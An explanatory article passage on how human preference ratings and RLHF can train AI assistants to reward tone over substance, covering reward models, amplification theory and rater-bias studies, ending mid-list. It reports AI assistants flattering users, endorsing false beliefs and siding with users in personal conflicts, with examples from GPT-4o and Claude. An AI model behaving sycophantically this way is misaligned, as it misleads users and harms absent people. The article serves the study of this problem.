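# How Human Preference Data Can Teach AI Advisers to Reward Tone over Substance

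## How ratings of advice become a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained partly on people's opinions of their replies. A developer shows someone two replies to the same message and asks which is better. Developers collect many of these answers, called preference data, and use them to train the assistant to give the sort of reply that people chose. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits this technique with making ChatGPT's successful release possible. Practitioners know well that people can choose a reply for reasons other than its correctness, and that a model can learn to produce replies that appeal for those reasons as well as for good ones.

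Advice about people's own lives exposes the weakness, because the comforting reply and the correct one may differ. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters a user who needs correction or challenge. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" more than they had a year earlier.

### One question, two replies

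Suppose a user has secretly read a partner's messages and asks an assistant whether this was wrong. The assistant might write a long, reassuring reply, telling the user that the worry was natural, that many people in love have done the same, and that the user should now be gentle with themselves. The reply also includes a list of calming exercises under bold headings, but it hardly mentions the partner.

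The other reply is three sentences long. It is kind about the fear that led the user to look, calls the reading a breach of the partner's trust, and advises owning up because the user owes the partner an apology.

Tone is how a reply delivers its message, including its warmth, reassurance, confidence, length and formatting. Substance is what the user learns from it, namely the facts, a judgement of the situation and a recommended action. The two can vary separately. A curt reply saying that everybody snoops would still excuse a user who had snooped, and a long, affectionate one could still advise the user to apologise.

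The short reply is an example of accountable advice. Where the facts call for it, such advice names the user's own part in a problem, considers the other people affected and sets out what would repair the harm. But if the partner had been making threats and the user had looked for signs of danger, telling the user to apologize could be bad advice. Accountable advice need not be stern. Lambert gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One is brusque and the other sympathetic, and both recommend practice and sleep or rest. The sympathetic one also suggests picking one or two points for the audience to remember, which makes it slightly better advice, so a rater would not be wrong to prefer it.

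### From a choice to a score

Training starts from a base model, which has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. Such a model can produce many facts but does not behave like an assistant. When Lambert gave one the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name and then continued with fragments of web text about gambling law and the calendar.

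Developers first correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For the question about the partner's messages, SFT would supply a single reply to copy. Preference training uses pairs of whole replies in which one is marked as worse, so the model also learns from negative examples.

For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, raters ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. Some early projects instead used an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one reply to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Most developers then keep only which reply won and discard how strongly the rater preferred it. A slight preference for the reassuring reply therefore counts as much as a strong one.

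The next step turns these choices into a reward model, which scores replies as raters would. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the user's message, A and B are two replies to it, and P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward r(x, A) is the score the reward model gives A as a reply to x, and r(x, B) is the score it gives B. The logistic function σ converts any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between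 the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

To fit the scores, developers minimise a penalty, −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), averaged over all the pairs. The penalty is small when the chosen reply has the higher score (about 0.13 if it leads by two points) and large when it has the lower score (about 2.13 if it trails by two). When the chosen reply trails, training raises its score relative to the rejected reply's.

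Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the reassuring reply about the partner's messages. The scores that best fit this vote put that reply ahead by log(60/40), or about 0.41 points. Some of the 60 may have liked the sympathy, others the length or the headings, and a few may have thought that reading the messages was harmless, but their votes look the same in the data. Lambert describes reward modelling as, at best, compressing a judgement with many dimensions into a single number, and here that number mixes a verdict about tone with a verdict about right and wrong. A reward model cannot separate the two from this pair alone, but it can partly do so if the data also includes pairs in which one reply has the better tone and the other the better moral judgement.

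The vote is also relative, so the winning reply in a pair only has to be better than the other, and both may be poor. If the assistant produces two soothing replies and no frank one, the rater has no way to reward frankness.

### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the reward model to work. The assistant writes replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left to run freely, this process can wreck a model. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and an assistant can drift into repeated text or sudden changes of language that happen to score well. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the starting model. In its standard form, training seeks to maximise

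average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where y is a reply that the assistant produces, π is the assistant in training and π_ref is the model it started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another; it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the price of drift. A large β keeps the assistant close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the score.

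This limit is good at preventing gibberish because the penalty is largest for text that the starting model would almost never write. It is much weaker against excessive reassurance, because any fine-tuned model already writes soothing replies some of the time, and making them more frequent adds a fairly small penalty. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this kind of optimization enlarges a bias that began in the ratings.

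Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but uses no separate reward model. For each recorded pair, it raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the starting model. The trained model still defines an implicit reward, which equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, plus a term that is the same for every reply to a prompt. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged. The system draws N replies to a message, scores them with the reward model, and shows the user the highest-scoring one. The three methods differ in stability and in how much computation they need, but any of them can carry a preference for reassurance from the original pairs to the replies.

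Commercial training combines several scores. OpenAI describes first fine-tuning a model on ideal replies written by people or existing models, then using reinforcement learning to reward answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the company's written rules, and that users like. Raters' preference for comforting answers therefore competes with other signals, and its effect depends on how much weight each signal gets, which outsiders seldom see.

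### Whose judgement counts

Much preference data comes from paid annotators, who work through specialist firms and follow detailed instructions. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Annotators have no stake in the quarrel over the partner's messages, which should help them to be fair. But they read quickly and in bulk, and Lambert leaves open whether they apply the instructions or their own values. He also asks, in a question inspired by John Schulman, an early developer of RLHF, whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. Separating the two roles might reduce sycophancy, but it makes collecting long conversations impractical.

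With thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the person who read the messages also judges the reply. Users rate one reply at a time, so they never see the frank alternative. These ratings are plentiful and reflect real use. OpenAI added them as another reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model that ran in ChatGPT.

Public votes fall somewhere in between. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type a message, receive replies from two anonymous models, and pick one or declare a tie. The site's main purpose is to rank models. Its voters compare two answers, but they too are usually judging replies to their own questions.

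An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares replies in place of a person. It receives the user's message, two candidate replies and instructions, which in one widely used version include a warning not to be swayed by length. Each judgement costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI judgements the reverse. People disagree with one another and with themselves, while a judge model tends to repeat the same error. Judge models also tend to favour their own replies over those of other models. Developers commonly train the models that serve as judges on preference data, so a tendency to favour reassurance could pass from people to the judge and then to the next assistant.

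As of 2026, developers mix all this with training material that no rater wrote or judged. Language models now write most of the example replies for SFT. Companies also publish specifications of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and can have a model revise its drafts to fit such a document or pick the reply that fits it better. Some training uses rubrics, which list criteria for a particular prompt. But Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback "continues to play a central role", and Lambert reports that leading companies still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The proportions used in the latest models are not public.

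### Why advice is hard to rate

Developers can directly reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests or a proof that a proof checker accepts. If such a reward favours bad answers, Shapira and colleagues point out, someone has specified the check wrongly. A reward learned from preferences has no such outside check. If most raters prefer answers that agree with the user, a reward model that favours agreement represents the raters' preferences accurately.

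Raters can miss the right answer even when one exists. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, compared replies that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written replies that confirmed it. People tended to prefer the truth, but not reliably. Those raters could in principle have looked up the facts, but when the question is whether someone owes an apology, there is no answer to look up. Even a careful rater then has little to go on except how sensible the reply sounds, which depends partly on its tone.

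The rater also hears only the user's account of the partner, and the user may have left out a promise never to look or a long history of being lied to. A good adviser would notice the gap and ask. But a confident verdict may look more helpful to the rater than a question, and the partner has no say in the rating. The 2026 study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues includes cases in which the assistant called absent people "toxic" or "narcissistic".

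Finally, the rating comes before the consequences. The user who reads the reassuring reply feels better within a minute and may press the thumbs-up button then. The training data never includes whether the partner later finds out, or how much worse the secret has made things. The same study describes users who sent personal messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft was delivered could not have recorded that regret. To capture it, a developer would have to ask users weeks later what happened, but most preference datasets contain only the first reaction.

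## Theory: how a small bias in ratings can grow during training

Even a slight preference for reassurance in raters' first reactions can matter. Suppose a user holds a mistaken view, and raters choose a reply that endorses it over one that corrects it 55% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that a model trained on these votes can end up endorsing such views much more than 55% of the time, depending on how often it agreed before training and how hard the developer trains it.

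The proofs concern prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. A reply has A = 1 if it endorses the belief and A = 0 if it does not, and a model's sycophancy is the average of A over its replies to such prompts. Errors the model would make without a cue from the user do not count. The definition suits factual questions best. To apply it to the user who read a partner's messages, someone must first decide that "I did nothing wrong" is a false belief.

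### How training reweights replies

The symbol β stood above for the price of moving away from the starting model, but Shapira and colleagues use it for the inverse, and so do the formulas below. A price of 0.1 is therefore a β of 10, and a larger β means more pressure towards high scores. The model that best satisfies the RLHF objective has a known form:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

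Here π_ref is the starting model, r(x, y) is the score of reply y to message x, and Z is the average of e^(β r) over the starting model's replies. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. If the starting model would never write a reply, its probability stays at zero.

The change in how often the model agrees follows directly:

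new share − old share = Cov(A, e^(β r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's replies. Since A is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side also equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the starting share of agreeing replies, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. Agreement grows if m₁ is greater than m₀ and shrinks if m₁ is smaller. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost never agrees, so a model that states a fact firmly whatever the user believes has little agreement for training to amplify.

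When training pressure is light, β is small and the weight e^(βr) is roughly 1 + βr, so comparing weights amounts to comparing average scores. Shapira and colleagues define the mean reward gap as the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of correcting replies. If the gap is positive, training the model to raise its score will make it more sycophantic, at least while the pressure is light.

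### What a 55% vote can do

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% vote puts the agreeing reply ahead by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β), with these results:

| Starting share of agreeing replies | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
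|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 5% | 6% | 13% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Only the top left figure matches the raters' vote. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain why in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. RLHF reproduces the raters' split between two replies when β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either. If the starting model favors one reply, that bias carries over into the trained model. With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, a 51% preference becomes 100%. A β of 10 is a realistic setting, since it corresponds to a penalty of 0.1 and their experiments included penalties of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

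They call the extreme case preference collapse, and they propose a different penalty under which the trained model keeps the raters' proportions. In the simplest version of this example, where the model chooses between two replies, that penalty would keep the share of agreeing replies at 55%. That is better than 88%, but the model would still endorse a mistake more often than not, because it would reproduce the raters' error.

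Best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N drafts, has a similar formula. If U is the proportion of the starting model's replies that score no higher than a given reply, then

new share − old share = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

This result describes the selection exactly, whereas the RLHF formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approaches. The result also depends only on how the replies are ranked. In the simplified example, an agreeing draft is chosen whenever there is one, so the final answer agrees 94% of the time with four drafts from a model that agrees half the time, and 56% of the time with sixteen drafts from a model that agrees 5% of the time. These figures would be the same whether agreeing drafts led by 0.002 points or 0.20. Because real scores overlap, some correcting drafts would outrank agreeing ones, and the share of agreeing answers would rise more slowly.

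### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

The 55% vote implied a reward gap because every agreeing reply had the same chance of winning. In practice, some replies are more likely to win than others, so the overall vote doesn't determine which group has the higher average score.

Only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing reply and one correcting reply, can separate the two groups' scores. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds that raters pick the agreeing reply. They then average these values over pairs drawn from the starting model and call the result the mixed-pair bias statistic. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices and the reward model has learned them perfectly, the statistic equals the mean reward gap.

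Averaging log-odds gives great weight to replies that lose almost every comparison. Suppose nine in ten of the replies that agree with the user who read the messages say gently that anyone might have done it, while the tenth says harshly that the partner deserved it. Raters pick a gentle reply over a frank one 60% of the time, but pick a harsh reply over a frank one only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies therefore win 54% of the votes. However, the log-odds are 0.41 for the gentle replies and −4.60 for the harsh ones, which gives a weighted average of −0.09. The reward model therefore scores agreeing replies lower than frank ones on average, even though they won most of the votes. Shapira and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for any average win rate below 100%.

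A negative gap gives little protection because it determines the direction of change only under light training. In this example, agreement falls for very small β but rises from a β of about 0.1 upwards. A model that starts out agreeing half the time reaches 57% at a β of 1 and 87% at a β of 5. By then, training has made the offensive replies too rare to offset the gentle ones, which raters preferred to frankness.

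Strong pressure can also favour correction. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing reply scores 1, while correcting replies usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If one correcting reply in a hundred scores 3, a model that starts out agreeing 50% of the time will agree 70% of the time at a β of 1, but less than 1% of the time at a β of 5. A few frank replies that raters score very highly could therefore outweigh many soothing ones with moderate scores, provided the starting model sometimes writes such frank replies and the reward model also scores them very highly. Rare agreeing replies with very high scores would have the opposite effect.

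Raters' choices may also fail to fit any set of scores. In another constructed case, an agreeing reply beats one correcting reply 98% of the time, that correcting reply beats a second correcting reply 94% of the time, and the second correcting reply beats the agreeing reply 64% of the time. No scores can reproduce such a circle. The mixed-pair statistic is 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. A statistic that is large enough compared with the reward model's errors still guarantees a positive gap. For example, when all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a statistic of 0.20 is enough if the model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average.

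### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score to any reply, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data, and their mistakes can add biases that no rater had. Developers also stop training early. Xiao and colleagues say this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because training still moves the model toward the same end point. Shapira and colleagues accept that departures from these assumptions could change the amplification they predict. The percentages in the table are best read as what the objective favours, not as forecasts for a particular assistant.

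The reward model also stays fixed in this theory, but developers may retrain it on comparisons between the assistant's newer replies. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF*, analyse the resulting feedback loop. They argue that standard methods ignore the assistant's influence on the next reward model, which leads to a failure they call alignment collapse. The worked example suggests one way repeated rounds could make the problem worse. At the start, half of all random pairs of replies are mixed, with one reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Once 88% of replies agree with the user, only about 21% of pairs are mixed, so a new round of ratings would give raters far fewer chances to choose a correction.

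### A penalty that cancels the drift

Developers can seldom remove a bias from the raters themselves. Shapira and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change in training that would stop agreement from rising. Among all models that endorse false beliefs no more often than the starting model, they pick the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would produce. A developer can reach it by running ordinary RLHF with a corrected score:

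corrected score = r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y), for prompts that convey a false belief

Subtracting λ from every agreeing reply divides the average weight of those replies by e^(βλ). The share of agreeing replies stays where it was if the reduced weight, m₁e^(−βλ), equals m₀, which gives

λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, the penalty is zero. In the 55% example, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.20β), so λ is 0.20 at every β, which exactly cancels the lead the votes created. When scores vary within the groups, the right λ changes with the amount of pressure.

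The penalty doesn't change the order of scores within each group, so training can still favour the kinder or clearer of two corrections. It also doesn't fix the starting model's faults, so a model that endorsed half of its users' false beliefs will still endorse half. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and the results might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ for all of them. This keeps average agreement steady, but agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

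All of this requires a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement. The developer has to know that the user's belief is false and that the reply endorses it, because penalizing all agreement would also penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an LLM judge, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. They expect trouble with implied views and selective framing, where a neutral reply is hard to tell from a soft endorsement.

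Training against an imperfect detector also makes the detector's errors matter more. Suppose it misses a fifth of the agreeing replies in the 55% example, and the developer applies the 0.20 penalty to the rest. At a β of 10, agreement still rises from 50% to 70%, and nearly two-thirds of the agreeing replies are now ones the detector misses. In advice, these might be replies that leave out the partner without ever saying the user was right. Shapira and colleagues did not try their penalty in training, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

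### Testing the prediction

They tested whether real reward models favour agreement, and whether this bias predicts the effect of optimization. Their prompts came from the factual questions that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had used to study sycophancy. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer, for instance by asking whether unused muscle becomes fat and hesitantly guessing that it does. In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

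A model given opposite instructions wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons scored them all. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, while correcting replies scored higher on the majority. The share favouring agreement was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar across three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

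Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement and ran best-of-N with a different model writing the drafts. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model had favoured it and fell on the others. The theory nearly guarantees this result when the same reward model sorts the prompts and picks the drafts. But the experiment also shows that a tilt measured on replies written to instruction carries over to replies that another model writes without such instructions. They also found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than in the fine-tuned model it came from, but this comparison covers only one pair of models and cannot show that the reward tilt caused the difference.

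The opposite instructions may have changed the tone of the replies as well as whether they agreed with the user. Replies written to support the user could also have been more assertive or more encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Part of the measured tilt may therefore be a preference for tone. The questions are also very different from requests for personal advice. Most have a checkable answer, although the set includes "What is your favorite color?", with blue as the user's suggestion, which seems to contain nothing to correct.

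### Where the raters' bias might come from

The mathematics assumes that the votes are biased and does not explain why. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may choose the more supportive reply even when they do not share the user's belief, or may choose the reply that matches a misconception of their own. If raters reward agreement with users on both sides of a debate, a reward model would learn to favour agreement in general, even from a politically balanced dataset.

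If raters' own beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves, since those prompts express their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models trained on such ratings will be more sycophantic than models trained on ratings by independent people. For the user who read the messages, this would mean comparing that user's thumbs-up with a stranger's rating of the same reply. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture directly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that the preference for agreeable replies varies between three datasets with different rating procedures, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether the conjecture is right.

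Independent raters may also be biased. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that stressful working conditions could change which replies raters prefer. Paid raters may spend long sessions reading about abuse, self-harm or loneliness, and some may also do safety labelling for the same contractor. The authors propose that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate without conditions and delay suggesting what to do next.

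They calculate that if strain affects a fifth of the ratings and raises the chance of picking the reassuring reply by 15 percentage points, an even vote becomes 53% in favor of that reply, giving it a score lead of about 0.12 points. If scores within each group are equal, as before, a β of 10 would then raise the share of reassuring replies from 50% to 77%.

Companies often check raters by comparing them with one another, which would miss a shift that affects them all. Testing the reward model on fresh votes from the same workforce would miss it too. Adding more raters helps less than it seems to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and assume a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Those raters give about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation does not increase the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure.

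They present this as a hypothesis and use invented values for the size of the effect. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, and no one knows how many preference raters have worked in similar conditions. To look for the effect, they propose giving a model 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, loneliness or lost relationships, neutral information, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. They would measure how early validation appears in each reply and how much validation the reply contains relative to suggestions for action. They expect a general training preference for warmth to raise validation on all the topics, and strain among raters to raise it mostly on the distressing ones.

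But a company might have trained a model to behave that way on purpose, so researchers could not identify the cause from the pattern alone. A more direct test would be to track individual raters and see whether their preference for unconditional validation grows as they read more distressing material. That would require rating histories and working records that AI companies and their contractors do not publish.

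## Preference records: which features of a reply people reward

AI companies keep their raters' records private, but researchers have published several large collections of ratings. Anyone can search these for features shared by the replies that raters chose. The clearest pattern is that people tend to prefer longer replies.

### Length and formatting

PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants, crowdworkers in 35 countries, first rated how much various qualities of an AI reply mattered to them. Each then held up to seven conversations, some on a subject of their choice and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 of these answers, written by 21 models and rated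 by 1,396 participants.

They measured twelve features of each answer's text and fitted this equation:

rating = conversation effect + Σ βₖxₖ + model effect + position effect + error

Here xₖ is the amount of feature k, in standard deviations, and βₖ is the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that feature. The conversation effect accounts for whatever the answers in a conversation share, such as a difficult question or a generous rater. The model effect accounts for differences in general quality between models, and the position effect accounts for the order of answers on the screen.

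Length had the largest coefficient. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher than an otherwise similar answer to the same message. Similarity to the user's message, a rough measure of relevance, added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93. Refusals and reminders that the writer is only an AI lowered the score by 2.14 points. Cautious phrases made almost no difference.

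These amounts are modest compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. Model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%. But when the topic was controversial, length counted for more (its coefficient was 1.68 points higher) and relevance counted for less. Controversial questions resemble personal advice in that the rater often has no correct answer to look up.

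PRISM capped the length of answers, and the median answer was 57 words, about as long as the three-sentence reply about the partner's messages. A longer answer in PRISM may have had room for a reason or a second suggestion, so these ratings are not evidence that people prefer 600 words of reassurance to 200.

After each conversation, participants also judged the qualities of the answer they had rated highest. They tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and names had almost no association with how factual they thought an answer was. Longer answers may have contained more facts, or readers may have taken length as a sign of knowledge. Nobody checked the facts in the answers, so the analysis cannot separate these explanations.

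### What people say they want

Before they saw any answers, participants gave helpfulness and relevance an average importance of 90 out of 100, factual content 89 and good writing 87. Reflecting the participant's own values came last, at 54. Participants were not asked about length.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who called a quality important also rewarded it more. The result depended on how they measured the quality. They first measured each quality with a text feature, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content. Participants who gave a quality high priority weighted the matching feature only 0.09 points more on average (standard error 0.08), which is indistinguishable from zero. When they instead used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, the extra weight rose to 0.93 points. When they deliberately paired each priority with opinions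 about a different quality, it fell to −0.06.

People who say that facts matter tend to favour models that other people find factual, so stated priorities do help predict ratings. But impressions of how factual a model is partly follow the length of its answers, and a person's opinion of a model averages over many answers. A developer could therefore ask raters to reward factual answers, receive sincere ratings, and still end up rewarding length.

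In comments written after the conversations, text-matching rules flagged at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. An independent coder confirmed about three-quarters of the flagged requests in each group but estimated that the rules missed around four-fifths of all such requests, mainly indirect ones.

Participants who asked for brevity more often in their other conversations rewarded length less. On the fitted line, a person who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a length coefficient about 6 points lower than someone who made no requests about length, enough to cancel the average reward for length. The association was weaker but still clear when Chen and colleagues counted only earlier conversations, so it does not depend on people explaining ratings they had already given. The order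 in which people ranked the surveyed qualities did not detectably improve this prediction, although participants who considered it more important for an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less.

Asking raters for their reasons would not have revealed the same information. The reasons participants gave for choosing an answer closely matched the qualities they perceived in it and were only weakly associated with its length. A rater may honestly report choosing the more helpful answer without knowing how much its length made it seem more helpful.

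People also differ in how much they reward length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, and the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven prefers shorter answers. A reward model fitted to everybody's ratings would still score answers for these participants by the average taste. Correcting this is difficult with a median of six conversations per participant. The most useful personal information raised the accuracy of predicting which answer someone would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%.

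### Friendliness, politeness and the same votes by other raters

PRISM is one dataset with unusually short answers, but the preference for length appears elsewhere. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared it with MultiPref, in which both experts and non-experts rated each pair of replies, and with votes from Chatbot Arena in the summer of 2024. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which reply in each pair showed more of each of 40 traits. They then calculated

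strength = (2 × agreement − 1) × relevance

where relevance is the share of pairs in which one reply shows more of the trait, and agreement is how often people preferred that reply. If one reply is friendlier in every pair and people choose it 60% of the time, the strength of friendliness is 0.20. If the replies differ in friendliness in only half the pairs, it is 0.10. A negative value means that people tended to choose the reply with less of the trait.

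| Trait of the reply | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Friendlier | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| More empathetic | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| More confident | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| More factually correct | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Agrees more with the user | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

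All three groups favoured length, formatting and confidence. Those in MultiPref and PRISM also noticeably favoured politeness, friendliness and empathy, but Chatbot Arena showed almost no such preference, so it would be too broad to say that human raters in general reward warmth. Part of the difference may be that PRISM's conversations lean towards values and controversy, while Arena visitors ask whatever they like.

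The row for factual correctness is the least reliable. When two of the paper's authors labelled a sample of pairs, Gemini's labels matched theirs 95% of the time on which reply was longer, but only 64% of the time on which was more correct. Findeis and colleagues warn that the model may exaggerate the link between correctness and features such as formatting. If so, some of the apparent preference for correct replies is actually a preference for style.

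Experts preferred longer replies less strongly than non-experts did, but they still preferred them. In MultiPref, the strength of this preference was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert ratings, and 0.37 in both sets from non-experts. It was 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the same pairs. GPT-4 Turbo also favoured structured formatting more than any human group did. Replacing people with this judge would have strengthened the reward for both length and formatting.

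A comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gives some idea of how much a model's style can change. One version competed on Chatbot Arena around the time of the model's release in April 2025, and Meta released the other to the public. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version prompts that the Arena version had already answered. The Arena version's replies were almost always longer and more enthusiastic, and used more bold and italic text. Earlier Arena votes had favoured length and formatting, but enthusiasm had a strength of only 0.03 in those votes, so they give little reason to expect the Arena version to be more enthusiastic.

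### Agreement with the user's views

Agreement barely registers in the table, yet it was the main concern of the best-known early analysis of preference records. In their 2023 study of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had published. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. The researchers then predicted people's choices with a Bayesian logistic regression:

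P(A beats B) = σ( Σ αᵢφᵢ )

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Each φᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on which reply has more of the feature, or 0 if they are level, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. The regression is Bayesian because it starts by assuming that each weight is probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then moves the estimates away from zero only if the data support it.

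The fitted weights predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. Since a short list of describable features did almost as well as a large neural network, the list plausibly captured most of what such a network could learn from this dataset.

Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose a reply if it matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, or if it was truthful. Matching the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though its rank changed with the details of the analysis. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which would turn an even split into 56% to 44%. That is close to the 55% vote in the theoretical example, where strong optimization turned a slight preference into a large change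 in behaviour.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the replies and the labelling model are several generations old. They also count agreement with the user whether or not the user is right. A reply should agree with a user who correctly thinks that a landlord has broken the law. The regression includes truthfulness as a separate feature, but this controls for whether the user is right only as far as GPT-4 could recognise the truth.

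The near-zero scores for agreeing with the user in Feedback Forensics are consistent with the older finding. Sharma and colleagues held other features constant, while the strength score measures each trait by itself. Strength also shrinks when the two replies seldom differ on a trait. If one reply agreed more with the user in only a tenth of Chatbot Arena pairs, a strength of 0.04 would mean that people chose that reply in 70% of those pairs. An average over coding questions, recipes and quarrels can also hide a strong preference that appears only in the quarrels.

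### Comfort in personal advice

Researchers studying advice need a measure that works when there is no fact to check. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, a person's desired self-image in a social encounter. They define social sycophancy as excessively protecting the user's face, either by affirming the user or by avoiding a challenge. In one of their examples, a man asks whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend of two years that he was broke. GPT-4o clears him, saying his actions were "unconventional" but came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

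ELEPHANT measures four kinds of behaviour:

- Validation sycophancy is comforting the user or affirming the user's perspective.
- Indirectness sycophancy is hedging or making vague suggestions in place of clear guidance.
- Framing sycophancy is accepting a doubtful premise in the user's question.
- Moral sycophancy is taking the user's side in a conflict whichever side the user is on.

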